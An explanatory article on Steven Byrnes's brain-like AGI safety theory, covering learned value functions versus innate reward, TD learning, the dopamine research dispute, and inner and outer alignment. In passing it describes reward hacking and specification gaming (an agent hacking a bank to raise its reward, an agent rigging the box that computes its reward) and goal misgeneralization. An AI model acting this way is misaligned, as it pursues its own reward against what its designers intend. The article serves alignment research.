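# Learned value functions and innate reward in the safety of brain-like AI

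## Reward, value and the two parts of a brain-like agent

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that uses principles of learning and motivation similar to those of the human brain. Researchers who study how to make it safe rely on a distinction between reward and value. For example, a woman who has never heard of mangosteens would find her first bite rewarding, because the human brain responds to sweetness from birth. But she doesn't want a mangosteen and won't cross town to buy one, because she doesn't know the fruit exists. Her actions depend on what she wants, which can differ from what would reward her.

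A machine built like the brain could have the same gap. A small hardwired part would issue reward, and a large learned part would come to value things by predicting that reward. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has done the most to work out what this means for safety. He set out the basic worry in March 2021 in *My AGI Threat Model*. The next day, in *A case for AGI safety research far in advance* (2021), he presented it to a wider audience as a reason to start on the problem early. The full statement came a year later in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen posts: one on definitions and motivation, six on neuroscience and eight on safety. A 225-page preprint followed in 2025. Byrnes has kept revising the series, most recently in January 2026. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* lists the substantial changes from that revision,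 including his forecast that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, or maybe more, or maybe less.

Few others work on this. An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* names Beren Millidge as another researcher who has connected this picture of the brain to AI safety. It also notes that the picture overlaps a good deal with Yann LeCun's plan for general AI, which has its own hardwired cost and learned critic. Jeff Hawkins's writings helped push Byrnes toward the two-part view, but Hawkins argues that reverse-engineering the learned part of the brain is harmless because that part has no goals by itself. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to run the learned part by itself.

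### Two subsystems and the loop between them

Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part starts out empty and learns its contents within a lifetime. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, he estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns this way. These parts form the Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Early in life its outputs are random and useless, such as twitches. Over time it builds a world-model, a store of concepts and predictions about how things work, mostly by predicting the next sensory input and correcting itself when the prediction fails. For example, a child who sees a ball land with a thud stops expecting that ball to bounce.

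The remaining tenth or less of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Evolution filled it with specific rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold, or feeling hungry when undernourished and starting to reward the cortex for finding food. Byrnes likens these rules to the fussy special cases in a company's tax software. They also explain how two similar learning systems can develop different skills. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while a human's might reward high social status, so squirrels get good at burying nuts and people get good at gaining status.

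The two parts can't simply share their contents. Mice have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when a dark blob expands overhead, because the blob is often a bird of prey. The visual cortex may well learn a pattern for expanding dark blobs too, but nothing fixes in advance which neurons will hold it, so the genome can't wire those neurons to the running circuit. The genome has to supply a second, hardwired visual system, which in mammals is the superior colliculus. The problem is worse for abstract concepts. People dread debt, even though the Steering Subsystem contains nothing that corresponds to debt, popularity or soy sauce.

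Byrnes's answer is a set of perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each takes the current thought as input and predicts one signal in the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal for a sweet taste, tears or goosebumps. Together they reduce a thought of any complexity to a short list of quantities that hardwired circuits can use. The most important predictor here estimates how good the thought is overall.

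Suppose someone in a stuffy room thinks, "I could open the window." The cortex has proposed this thought, and the Thought Assessors score it: cool air soon, slight effort, good on balance. The Steering Subsystem combines those scores with its own information about temperature, hunger and pain, and produces a signal, which Byrnes calls valence, that marks the thought as good or bad. If valence is positive, the thought stays and grows stronger, and the person gets up. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. In the first post of his *Valence series*, Byrnes compares this to how some bacteria swim, going straight when things go well and tumbling into a new direction when they don't. He suspects that the brain's mechanism descends from the bacterial one.

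Valence is different from pleasure, though the two are easy to confuse. A person who climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater may not enjoy the climb, but the thought "I'm getting a sweater" has positive valence, or they would have stayed on the sofa. Valence also belongs to thoughts, not actions. The same person can find the thought "I will go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" appealing and be put off by "I will go to that loud, cold, smelly gym." Both thoughts are about the same trip, and whether the person goes depends on which one prevails.

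Neuroscientists disagree about how much of this is true of real brains, above all about whether the cortex starts out empty. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly endorses the idea that it does. Byrnes expects Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists to reject it, since they hold that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. The *Asterisk* essay, which is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details". It cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That is roughly where special-purpose rules should be if Byrnes is right, but the finding is little evidence about the state of the cortex at birth. The anatomy may matter less for safety than it seems to, because engineers could build a machine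 with these two parts even if the brain turned out to be messier.

### The same picture in the language of machine learning

Most of these parts have counterparts in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* describes as the study of how agents learn by trial and error. The reward function is the hardwired part of the agent that scores what is happening now. In animals it consists of innate drives, which score pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. In a machine it is code, and programmers can write any drive they like, including one that no animal has had, such as a drive to raise the balance of a particular bank account.

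The learned value function, or critic, is trained to estimate how good a situation or plan is by predicting the reward it will lead to. An actor-critic system pairs the critic with an actor, which proposes things to do or think. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a world-model, so the agent can predict what a plan would lead to before trying it. Byrnes uses "model-based reinforcement learning" loosely, to mean that the brain has a model, learns from reward, and uses both to decide. He doesn't claim that the brain runs any published algorithm.

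In his picture, the cortex supplies the actor and the world-model, the Thought Assessor for overall goodness is the critic, and the Steering Subsystem holds the reward function. Valence resembles both a reward function and a value function. Pain can lower it directly, as a reward function would. But the idea of walking to the shop for candy can have positive valence long before any candy arrives, which is how a value function behaves. The Steering Subsystem sometimes leaves the critic's estimate unchanged and sometimes overrides it.

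All of the agent's desires ultimately come from its reward function, including, according to Byrnes, compassion and the love of justice. He gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. If its reward function always returns zero, it will make random moves forever and never start to pursue justice.

### Why value is not a copy of reward

Reward and value take different inputs. The reward function scores what happens, while the value function scores thoughts made of learned concepts, so it can score anything the agent can think about and nothing else. If an agent has no concept of a mangosteen, its value function can't score one, even though its reward function would score eating one well. People can also value things that no innate drive responds to. Byrnes's 2021 post gives the examples of liking or disliking the idea that the universe is infinite, and the idea of surgery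 on one's own brainstem to change what one finds rewarding. The second example matters for safety because it shows that an agent's value function may score the agent's own reward function.

In that post Byrnes went on to describe the mismatch itself as a problem. The value function might differ from the reward function, he wrote, and in fact it was bound to. A commenter on *My AGI Threat Model* objected that nobody should want the two to be equal. The job of a value function is to add up the reward still to come:

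V(now) = expected total of (reward now + reward at the next moment + reward at the moment after that + …)

Textbook versions usually count later rewards for somewhat less, but the idea is the same. The commenter's example was an agent that gets reward for being high up. Suppose the reward each second is the agent's height in metres, and value is the total over ten seconds. A child about to go down a three-metre slide collects 3, then 2, then 1, then nothing, for a total of 6. A child who stays on a one-metre step collects 1 every second, for a total of 10. The top of the slide has three times the reward of the step but a lower value, so a value function that matched the reward function there would be wrong.

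Byrnes defended part of what he had meant. He argued that when someone puts on their shoes to go and buy candy because they picture themselves eating it, value is standing in for the reward at the moment of eating. After many such trips, putting on the shoes may seem worthwhile out of habit, without any picture of candy. The commenter disagreed even about the first case. Given the whole imagined trip, the commenter argued, the reward function returns a series of numbers, one for each moment, while the value function returns a single number that should also take in the sugar crash afterwards. Byrnes conceded that he had switched carelessly between the two ideas and said he would change the wording. The worry that remains is more precise, namely that the learned value function may differ from the expected sum of rewards.

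That leaves open how accurate the estimates must be. The commenter suggested that they must never be catastrophically wrong, and that being right on average isn't enough. This standard is hard to meet for anything that learns from limited experience.

### Two meanings of inner and outer alignment

Byrnes calls an AGI aligned when it has the motivations its designers intended, whatever those were. *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of the series, divides this into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the match between what the designers intend and what the reward function rewards. Inner alignment is the match between the reward function and the learned value function. The value the agent assigns to a plan should reflect the reward that carrying out the plan would bring.

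Suppose a company wants honest profit and writes a reward function that tracks its bank balance. If breaking into the bank's computers would also raise the reward, outer alignment has failed. Researchers often call this specification gaming. If instead the agent puts a high value on a plan that wouldn't raise the balance, inner alignment has failed, which is commonly called goal misgeneralization. An agent with neither failure is trying to do what its designers wanted it to try to do.

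The distinction between outer and inner failures is clearest when reward depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Byrnes calls this behaviorist reward, and nearly every reward function in the research literature is of this type. Reward in the brain is not, because the Steering Subsystem also responds to the Thought Assessors' outputs for the current thought. When reward depends on thoughts, the distinction is sometimes less clear.

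These terms come from a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which uses them for a different process. In that paper, an outer process, such as evolution or the training of a neural network, searches through possible algorithms and finds one that pursues goals of its own. Inner alignment in that sense is the match between what the search selected for and what the resulting algorithm pursues. Byrnes treats the genome as the counterpart of source code, so evolution plays the role of the programmers. In his account, the innate drives are the reward function, and the learning that matters takes place within a single life.

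The two usages classify the appeal of diet soda differently. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought out sugar, and their descendants now drink something sweet with no calories. In the 2019 sense this is an inner alignment failure, because evolution selected for survival and reproduction but produced a creature that seeks sweetness. In Byrnes's sense it is an outer failure, because the innate drive rewards a sweet taste, which no longer reliably indicates calories. An inner failure in his sense would be a person who still craves a brand after the maker has changed the recipe, and who expects to enjoy the next can more than they will.

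## How reward trains the value function

A newly built value function returns meaningless numbers. Training improves it by comparing each prediction with what happens a moment later. The standard rule for this comparison is temporal-difference (TD) learning.

### The TD error

At any moment the agent has an estimate, V(now), of the reward still to come. One step later it has received some reward, r, and has a fresh estimate, V(next), of what remains. The later numbers rest on more information, so TD learning treats them as the right answer and measures how far off the earlier estimate was:

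TD error = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent then corrects the earlier estimate by a fraction α of the error, where α is the learning rate:

new V(now) = old V(now) + α × TD error

Suppose a child tries a new kind of sweet. She sees the wrapper, then eats the sweet, which brings a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discount (γ = 1), and the values of the wrapper and the bite both start at 0. On the first trial, the wrapper's value doesn't change, because the wrapper brings no reward and the bite that follows has no value yet. The bite brings a reward of 1 where the prediction was 0, so the error is 1 and the bite's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the wrapper leads to a bite worth 0.5, so there is now an error at the wrapper too.

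| Trial | Error at the wrapper | Wrapper's value afterwards | Error at the bite | Bite's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The wrapper itself never brings reward. It gains value only because it leads to something that already has value, and after enough sweets both values approach 1. If the child then gets an empty wrapper, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the wrapper's value drops from 1 to 0.5.

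The prediction error also moves earlier. At first it occurs only at the bite. After many sweets, the bite produces almost no error, and the error occurs when the wrapper appears, because nothing beforehand predicted the wrapper.

In this example, value moves back one step per trial, which works for two steps but is far too slow for long plans. Byrnes points out that if each step lasted 0.3 seconds, a person would need about ten million holidays before they could look forward to one a month ahead. He argues that people learn faster because some thoughts last for many steps. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite of the sandwich, so a predictor that takes thoughts as input can connect it to food after a single lunch. This learning depends on which thoughts happen to be active when the reward arrives, so the predictor may connect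 the reward to the wrong ones.

### One predictor for each innate signal

TD learning usually learns one prediction, value, from one quantity, reward. Byrnes thinks the brain does something similar for hundreds of quantities at once. He builds up to this in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* with the example of a golfer who is often hit in the face by a ball half a second after hearing someone yell "Fore!" and soon starts to flinch at the shout.

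A circuit that learns when to flinch needs three kinds of connection. Context lines carry anything that might be informative, such as sights, sounds and the knowledge that one is playing golf. The output line commands the flinch. The supervisor line signals, just afterwards, whether a flinch was needed. In the simplest version, the circuit tracks which context lines tend to fire 0.3 seconds before the supervisor line and strengthens their connections to the output. The circuit learns to ignore irrelevant context, so including it does no harm.

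This is supervised learning, in which the learner finds out what it should have done. In reinforcement learning, it finds out only how well it did and has to discover a better action by trial and error. Supervised learning is much faster where it is possible, but Byrnes notes that it often isn't, as when a mathematician's proof fails and no signal specifies the step they should have taken instead.

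Each Thought Assessor is a predictor supervised by its own innate signal. The one for tears, for example, might learn that thoughts of kittens shivering in the rain tend to come before crying. After that, a person can bring on tears by imagining the kittens, though they can't cry at will the way they can wiggle a thumb. People's control over tears, saliva and goosebumps is indirect, as we would expect if each has a predictor with its own supervisor, and Byrnes takes this as mild evidence for his picture.

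### Override and deference

A fraction of a second's warning is enough for a flinch but not for digestion, which works better if enzymes are ready before the meal. Byrnes extends the predictions further ahead in time by adding a hardwired switch with two modes to the Steering Subsystem.

In override mode, the Steering Subsystem acts on its own evidence instead of the predictor's output. If the person is eating and has too few enzymes, it signals for more. If it has been signaling for enzymes for a long time and no food has arrived, it stops. In both cases it also sends the correct output back to the predictor, which learns to produce that output slightly earlier next time.

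In defer-to-predictor mode, the Steering Subsystem has no evidence for or against the prediction, so it acts on the prediction and then sends it back as if it were the correct answer. While the person's situation and thoughts stay the same, the error is zero and the predictor learns nothing, so a wrong prediction can persist until an override arrives. When the person's thoughts change, the prediction changes too, and the new prediction serves as the correct answer for the previous moment. This update is the TD rule without the reward term.

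Together, the two modes train the predictor to output the value of the next override, even if that override is ten minutes away. If the next override is uncertain, the predictor learns to output the average of the possible values.

Byrnes illustrates this with a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him climb a twelve-foot ladder and stand at the top until the fear stopped. He was terrified for about fifteen minutes, then the fear suddenly vanished, and afterwards he loved climbing ladders. On Byrnes's reading, nothing corrected the fear prediction while the boy's situation stayed the same. Eventually a brainstem circuit calmed his body because no harm had come, and that override gave the predictor its first error signal since the climb. The story fits the model, but it is one anecdote, and Byrnes says he has only run the algorithm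 in his head and hasn't simulated it.

### From many predictors to one value

The predictor for valence has the same two modes. While a person climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater, the Steering Subsystem has no independent evidence that anything good is happening, so it defers to the learned value function and the person keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on and the skin is warm, the Steering Subsystem overrides the value function.

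The Steering Subsystem can also use the other Thought Assessors when it overrides the valence prediction. In one experiment, rats learned to avoid a cue that came before a mouthful of disgustingly salty water. Researchers then deprived the rats of salt, and they approached the cue at once, before they had tasted salt in the new state. TD learning with a single value can't explain this, because the cue's value had only ever been negative. In Byrnes's account, the valence predictor still produced a negative value, but a separate predictor indicated that salt was coming. The Steering Subsystem would then have combined that prediction with the body's need for salt and overridden the negative value.

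Byrnes adds that the learning rate must sometimes fall to zero. Suppose a student doing algebra wonders whether to take the square root of both sides, and 0.2 seconds later a phone alarm reminds them of an appointment. Under the plain TD rule, the pleasure or dread of the appointment would change the value of taking the square root, which makes no sense. He calls his version "TD learning with sporadic power outages" and thinks the outages also explain how people can leave a half-finished plan and come back to it.

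In a bigger departure from the textbooks, the value function in Byrnes's circuit estimates roughly the next override instead of the sum of future rewards. The two are the same in a game like Go, where the only reward comes at the end, and in the example of the child with the sweet, but they differ when rewards keep arriving. Byrnes argues for his version with the example of a stubbed toe. A toe that hurts for forty seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty, though a sum would make it twice as bad. He concedes that a sum could produce the same result if the reward function were more complicated.

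In Byrnes's version, foresight has to come from the world-model and from what the agent happens to consider. A jelly bean that tastes good now and causes a disaster tomorrow would get a high value if the taste is the next override. Byrnes argues that a person who knows about the disaster thinks of it while deciding, and that thought makes the plan look bad. An agent that never thinks of the disaster will eat the jelly bean. Byrnes doesn't think the choice between the two versions matters much overall, and the arguments about safety are mostly the same under either.

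### Dopamine as a prediction error

The best-known evidence that brains compute something like a TD error comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague drew on recordings from single neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the cue instead, and the juice caused no change. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due. These patterns match the errors in the sweet example, which are +1 at the bite early on, then +1 at the wrapper and 0 at the bite, and −1 when the wrapper is empty. Neuroscientists found this evidence persuasive because one equation accounts for all three patterns.

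Later work suggests that the brain stores more than a single average when it predicts reward. Will Dabney and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, analysed recordings from mice that received drops of water in seven different sizes. Some neurons responded to a middling drop as better than expected and others responded to it as worse, which would not happen if they all compared the drop with the same average. Together, the neurons carried information about the whole spread of possible rewards. A value function that represents this spread could distinguish a certain reward from a gamble with the same average. In 2025 the Champalimaud Foundation described further work, published in *Nature*, on how dopamine neurons represent the timing as well as the size of future rewards.

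Byrnes needs more than this because his theory has many predictors. The *Asterisk* essay gives the example of fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartment of the fly's learning centre. In mammals, Byrnes thinks most of the Thought Assessors are in the striatum and nearby regions, and that dopamine neurons carry the supervisory signals back to them. He says the experimental evidence seems consistent with this but isn't very solid. He has rewritten much of the anatomy since 2022 because he decided he had been confused about it. The idea of an array of predictors is older and better supported than his account of where they are.

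### The retrospective challenge

In 2022 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, argued that dopamine isn't a prediction error at all. According to Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, animals learn by looking backwards from a reward to its likely cause. When the child eats a sweet, her brain checks whether a wrapper came first, and whether wrappers come before sweets more often than chance would predict. It can then convert the backward association into a forward one with Bayes' rule:

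P(sweet follows wrapper) = P(wrapper preceded sweet) × P(sweet) / P(wrapper)

The backward and forward associations can differ a lot. If every sweet comes in a wrapper but nine in ten wrappers are empty, the backward association (from sweet to wrapper) is 100% and the forward one (from wrapper to sweet) is 10%. On this account, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning.

The researchers ran eleven tests in mice, in cases where the two theories make different predictions. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should be largest at the start, when the sugar is a surprise, and shrink as the mouse learns that sugar comes in this place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every animal. In another test, one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar, and the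 researchers suppressed dopamine between the second cue and the sugar. According to TD learning, the mice shouldn't have learned, but all of them did. The researchers also didn't see the dopamine response move gradually back from the reward to the cue, although another group had reported this shift earlier that year.

Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that TD learning depends on how the animal divides time into states, and that a theorist with enough freedom to choose the states might fit almost any result. Their results count against versions of TD learning that make the usual choices of states.

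In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues at Harvard (2025) trained mice to expect water after an odour, then added extra water between trials. For some mice the extra water came without warning, and for others a second odour announced it. Licking and dopamine responses to the first odour fell only when the extra water came unannounced. The backward theory doesn't predict that difference, because in both cases much of the water arrives without the first odour. TD learning predicts it if the waiting time between trials can have its own value. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so the first odour signals a smaller increase in value. A commentary published with the study, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concluded that the findings reaffirm the TD account.

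In February 2026, Burke, Taylor and colleagues reported in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* that mice learned a tone's meaning in 8.8 trials on average when trials were ten minutes apart, but needed 94 when they were one minute apart. Learning therefore took about the same total time with roughly a tenth as many trials. This relationship broke down at gaps of an hour, where the mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3. A standard TD model has no mechanism to produce this pattern, since the modeller picks the learning rate, α. When the researchers scaled α by the time between rewards, TD learning came fairly close to the mice's behaviour, but the backward model still did better.

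The San Francisco group also tested forgetting in a January preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). They first taught mice that each of two tones led to sugar half the time. Some mice then heard the first tone without sugar until they stopped responding to it. When the sugar came back, they relearned the tone within a few trials, so the old association had survived. Other mice had the same unrewarded trials mixed with trials in which the second tone still brought sugar. They relearned the first tone as slowly as if it were new, and 40% never did. Getting sugar without the first tone, rather than hearing the tone without sugar, seems to have erased the association. Suppressing dopamine at the moment of reward prevented the erasure.

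Defenders of the TD account have been revising it. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, found that mice licked more on trials where the cue caused a bigger dopamine response, even after learning was complete. They concluded that dopamine affects behaviour immediately as well as driving learning. This makes the other experiments harder to interpret, because many of them use licking to measure what a mouse has learned. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* reports unpublished mouse data in which dopamine neurons compute the TD error from signals sent by the striatum, where Byrnes puts the value function. Priestley and Akam (2026) discuss the finding that dopamine often climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward, as if it signalled value itself, but they note that this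 reading is hard to reconcile with the evidence for prediction errors in many species and settings.

As of late 2026, neither theory explains everything. The San Francisco group produced most of the evidence against TD learning, and the Harvard group produced much of the recent evidence for it, including the circuit data. Textbook TD learning, with a fixed learning rate and simple states, seems to be wrong about how mice learn, but a more elaborate version may well fit the evidence.

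In both accounts, experience of reward gives value to things that had none, and the animal then acts on what it has learned. That shared feature is what matters most for the safety argument. An engineer can also use TD learning in a machine regardless of how mice learn. The dispute matters more for anyone who hopes to remove a bad valuation by withholding reward. In the sweet example, enough empty wrappers bring the value back to zero for good. If a brain-like agent learned as the San Francisco mice seem to, the old valuation would be dormant instead, and a few rewards could bring it back.

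### If the cortex doesn't start out empty

A more basic objection is that Byrnes may be wrong about how much the brain learns, since some abilities appear very early. A commenter on *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* cited newborn opossums, which climb into their mother's pouch and find a teat after a gestation of less than two weeks. The commenter added that people everywhere tend to match the made-up word "bouba" with round shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones, and that four-month-old babies seem to do so too.

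Byrnes thinks the brainstem could handle the opossum's climb, perhaps by following a smell and turning at random when something is in the way. He cites a 1982 study in which infant rats without a cortex appeared to suckle normally. As for the babies, he replies that even a three-month-old has had four million waking seconds to learn, and that all babies have similar bodies and similar innate reactions to sharp things and sharp noises. These replies are reasonable, but they show only that early abilities are compatible with an empty cortex. The study of four-month-olds is weak evidence for either side because it had twelve babies and excluded another thirteen.

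The commenter proposed a compromise in which the genome sets some of a learning circuit's initial connections, so that the circuit works a little from birth and improves with learning. Fruit flies may have something like this. Byrnes would bet against it in humans, but he says it would change nothing important for him. The circuit would still need a learning algorithm and supervisory signals, nearly all the information in the adult brain would still come from learning, and genetically specified wiring still couldn't depend on any particular neuron keeping its meaning.

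That reply works for a head start, but less well for the specialised modules that evolutionary psychologists expect to find in the cortex. If the cortex had, say, a built-in concept of another person in a known place, the genome could wire reward to it directly. Byrnes's explanation of how innate drives connect to concepts would then be unnecessary for that concept, and human kindness would be a poorer guide to what reward alone can teach a machine. In *Two subsystems* he also suggests that researchers could plausibly reverse-engineer the learned part of the brain within a decade or two. That would be harder if it contained much inherited detail as well as a learning algorithm.

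The gap between reward and value would remain, because the brain would have to learn how bad it is to be in debt and could get this wrong. The same is true of a machine whose network starts from random weights, as artificial networks usually do.

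## The argument that learned values, not reward, decide what the agent pursues

Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, and he has read neuroscience papers about how it acts on the brain, but he feels more or less neutral about taking it. He points out that reading about cocaine, unlike using it, doesn't get people addicted.

He uses the example to support a claim about any agent that learns its values from reward. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

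1. The agent chooses among plans by how good each one seems while the agent is considering it.
2. How good a plan seems depends on the learned value function, which scores the concepts that make up the thought of the plan.
3. The value function changes when the agent experiences reward. It doesn't change when the agent merely comes to believe that something would be rewarding.
4. Therefore, an agent can know that a plan would bring a great deal of reward and still not want to carry it out.

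Suppose an agent's world-model correctly predicts that a drug would bring a reward of 100 and a walk would bring 5. The agent has been on many walks, so its value function scores a walk at about 5. It has never taken the drug, so the thought of the drug scores 0. An agent that chose by predicted reward would take the drug, but Byrnes's agent goes for a walk. If someone then gives it the drug, the prediction error is 100, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the drug's value rises to 50. From then on, the agent prefers the drug to walking.

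Before that first dose, the agent might notice that its prediction conflicts with its valuation. Noticing this wouldn't correct the valuation, because the value function learns from actual reward, not from beliefs about reward.

Theorists often describe reinforcement learners differently. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, study an agent that picks the policy, or rule for acting, with the highest expected utility given its beliefs. For reinforcement learners, utility is usually the discounted sum of rewards. A convincing paper about cocaine would be enough to change what this agent does, because expected utility depends on everything the agent believes. Everitt and Hutter admit that practical agents are rarely like this. They study the ideal partly because any intelligent agent has an incentive to reason more like it, so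 real agents may approach it as they get smarter.

That incentive is real, but it doesn't refute premise 3. Better reasoning gives an agent more accurate beliefs about where its plans lead, but it gives an agent that cares about walks no reason to care about the sum of its future rewards instead.

### Two related arguments

Alex Turner reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained to eat pizza would choose the reward over the pizza if it could have only one. Turner argues that reinforcement learning probably won't produce agents whose main goal is reward in this sense.

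Turner's argument depends on credit assignment, the process that determines which concepts gain or lose value when reward arrives. Suppose someone goes out for pizza, and the first bite brings reward. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. Turner accepts that someone who eats while thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be may come to care more about reward.

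Turner argues that training selects for anything that goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for wanting reward. This is a reply to the objection that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. An agent that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal and one that wants to reach red things will do equally well. Turner adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that make it their goal.

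A footnote in Turner's essay describes a case that is awkward for his view. He thinks most people about to eat pizza would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. Pleasure may not be the same as reward, and Turner says he doesn't know how they are related. But if he is right about the pizza, people care at least partly about something close to reward. He thinks these motives will usually be secondary, though he has since dropped one argument for that view, that agents learn to want other things before they have any concept of reward. That argument fails for a system that already understands the concept when reinforcement learning begins.

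Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that in the real world reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. The alternative is an observation-utility agent, which uses a utility function to score the futures it imagines.

The researcher Abram Demski explains the difference with a box that computes reward. A reward maximizer predicts what the box will output, so it would rig the box to output more if it could. An observation-utility agent uses the box as it is now to score every future, including the one in which it rigs the box. The current box was built to score other things, so it doesn't score that future any higher because of the rigging.

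Byrnes thinks his agent is closer to the second kind, because it scores imagined plans with its current values. Unlike that kind, it keeps revising those values as it learns, usually toward a better match with the reward function.

Dewey also proposed a value learner, an agent that is unsure which utility function is right. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that this agent assigns probabilities to many utility functions and updates those probabilities as it acts and observes. It scores each possible future using the probabilities it would hold in that future, so information alone can change what it pursues. Byrnes's agent can use information to revise what it expects from a plan, but its values change only through reward.

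| Agent | How it chooses | What changes its wants |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | By predicted reward | Nothing, since it always wants reward |
| Observation-utility agent | By a utility function its designers supplied | Nothing, as long as the function stays fixed |
| Value learner | By a weighted mix of possible utility functions | Evidence about which function is right |
| Turner's agent | By tendencies that past reward has strengthened | Reward |
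| Byrnes's agent | By a learned value function applied to its thoughts | Reward |

Turner and Byrnes both reject Dewey's claim that reinforcement learning can only define reward maximizers, but they have different agents in mind. In 2023 Turner added a note that his essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies to act without giving it a world-model to plan with. Byrnes's agent does plan, so Turner's essay can't establish premises 1 and 2 for it.

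Turner advises researchers to stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize and to treat reward as a tool for building good habits of thought. Byrnes thinks the choice of reward function still matters, because learned values tend to move toward what it rewards.

### Planners that look up the reward

Premises 1 and 2 describe one design, and engineers can build others. In response to Turner, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Their disagreement prompted *When is reward ever the optimization target*, which asks for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms these are.

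AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is an obvious candidate. It searches ahead through possible moves. When the search reaches the end of a game, AlphaZero uses the actual result, and when the search stops earlier, it uses a learned estimate of who is winning. A planner of this general kind scores a plan n steps long like this:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ × V(where the plan has led)

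The r terms are the rewards the planner expects along the way, and V is the learned value function. V counts for less as the planner looks further ahead. With γ = 0.9, its weight is about 0.35 after ten steps and about 0.005 after fifty. A planner that looks far enough ahead chooses almost entirely by expected reward, so premise 2 holds more for some designs than for others.

Much then depends on where the planner gets its expected rewards. A network that has learned only from rewards the agent has received would have the same blind spot as the value function, since its forecast for an untried drug would be a guess based on other experiences. If the planner instead uses the agent's general knowledge, including what the agent has read, then premise 3 fails and the agent goes looking for the drug. Engineers could build such an agent, and Byrnes's conclusion wouldn't apply to it.

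The planner could also apply the hardwired reward function directly to imagined futures, much as Yann LeCun's design does with a hardwired cost. This is easy in chess, where a few lines of code can detect checkmate on an imagined board. It is harder in the real world, because the world-model has to represent the future in a form the hardwired function can evaluate. The resulting observation-utility agent would have no special interest in its own reward signal, but its learned values wouldn't ultimately decide what it pursues.

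According to Byrnes, the brain has no such direct route, because the Steering Subsystem gets information about the future only from the Thought Assessors. Premises 1 and 2 aren't true of every capable planner, but if he is right, they are roughly true of people and would be true of a machine that copied this part of the brain.

### Acting on hearsay

Premise 3 seems to conflict with everyday life. A woman who hears that mangosteens are delicious may well buy one. Many people who try cocaine for the first time have presumably heard that it feels good.

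Byrnes's account can accommodate this. The woman already values deliciousness because she has eaten delicious things. When she learns that mangosteens are delicious, deliciousness becomes part of her thought of buying one, which makes the thought more appealing. Premise 3 should therefore say more carefully that information changes which concepts a plan brings to mind, while experience of reward changes how much the agent values those concepts.

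An agent can have a concept of reward, or of feeling good, and that concept can gain value like any other. Once it has, knowing that a plan would be rewarding makes the plan somewhat more attractive, which weakens the conclusion that learned values, not reward, decide what the agent pursues. The size of this effect depends on how much value the concept has gained, which could be far less than the reward would justify. Byrnes is also cautious, saying that credit assignment doesn't update *strongly* on hearsay.

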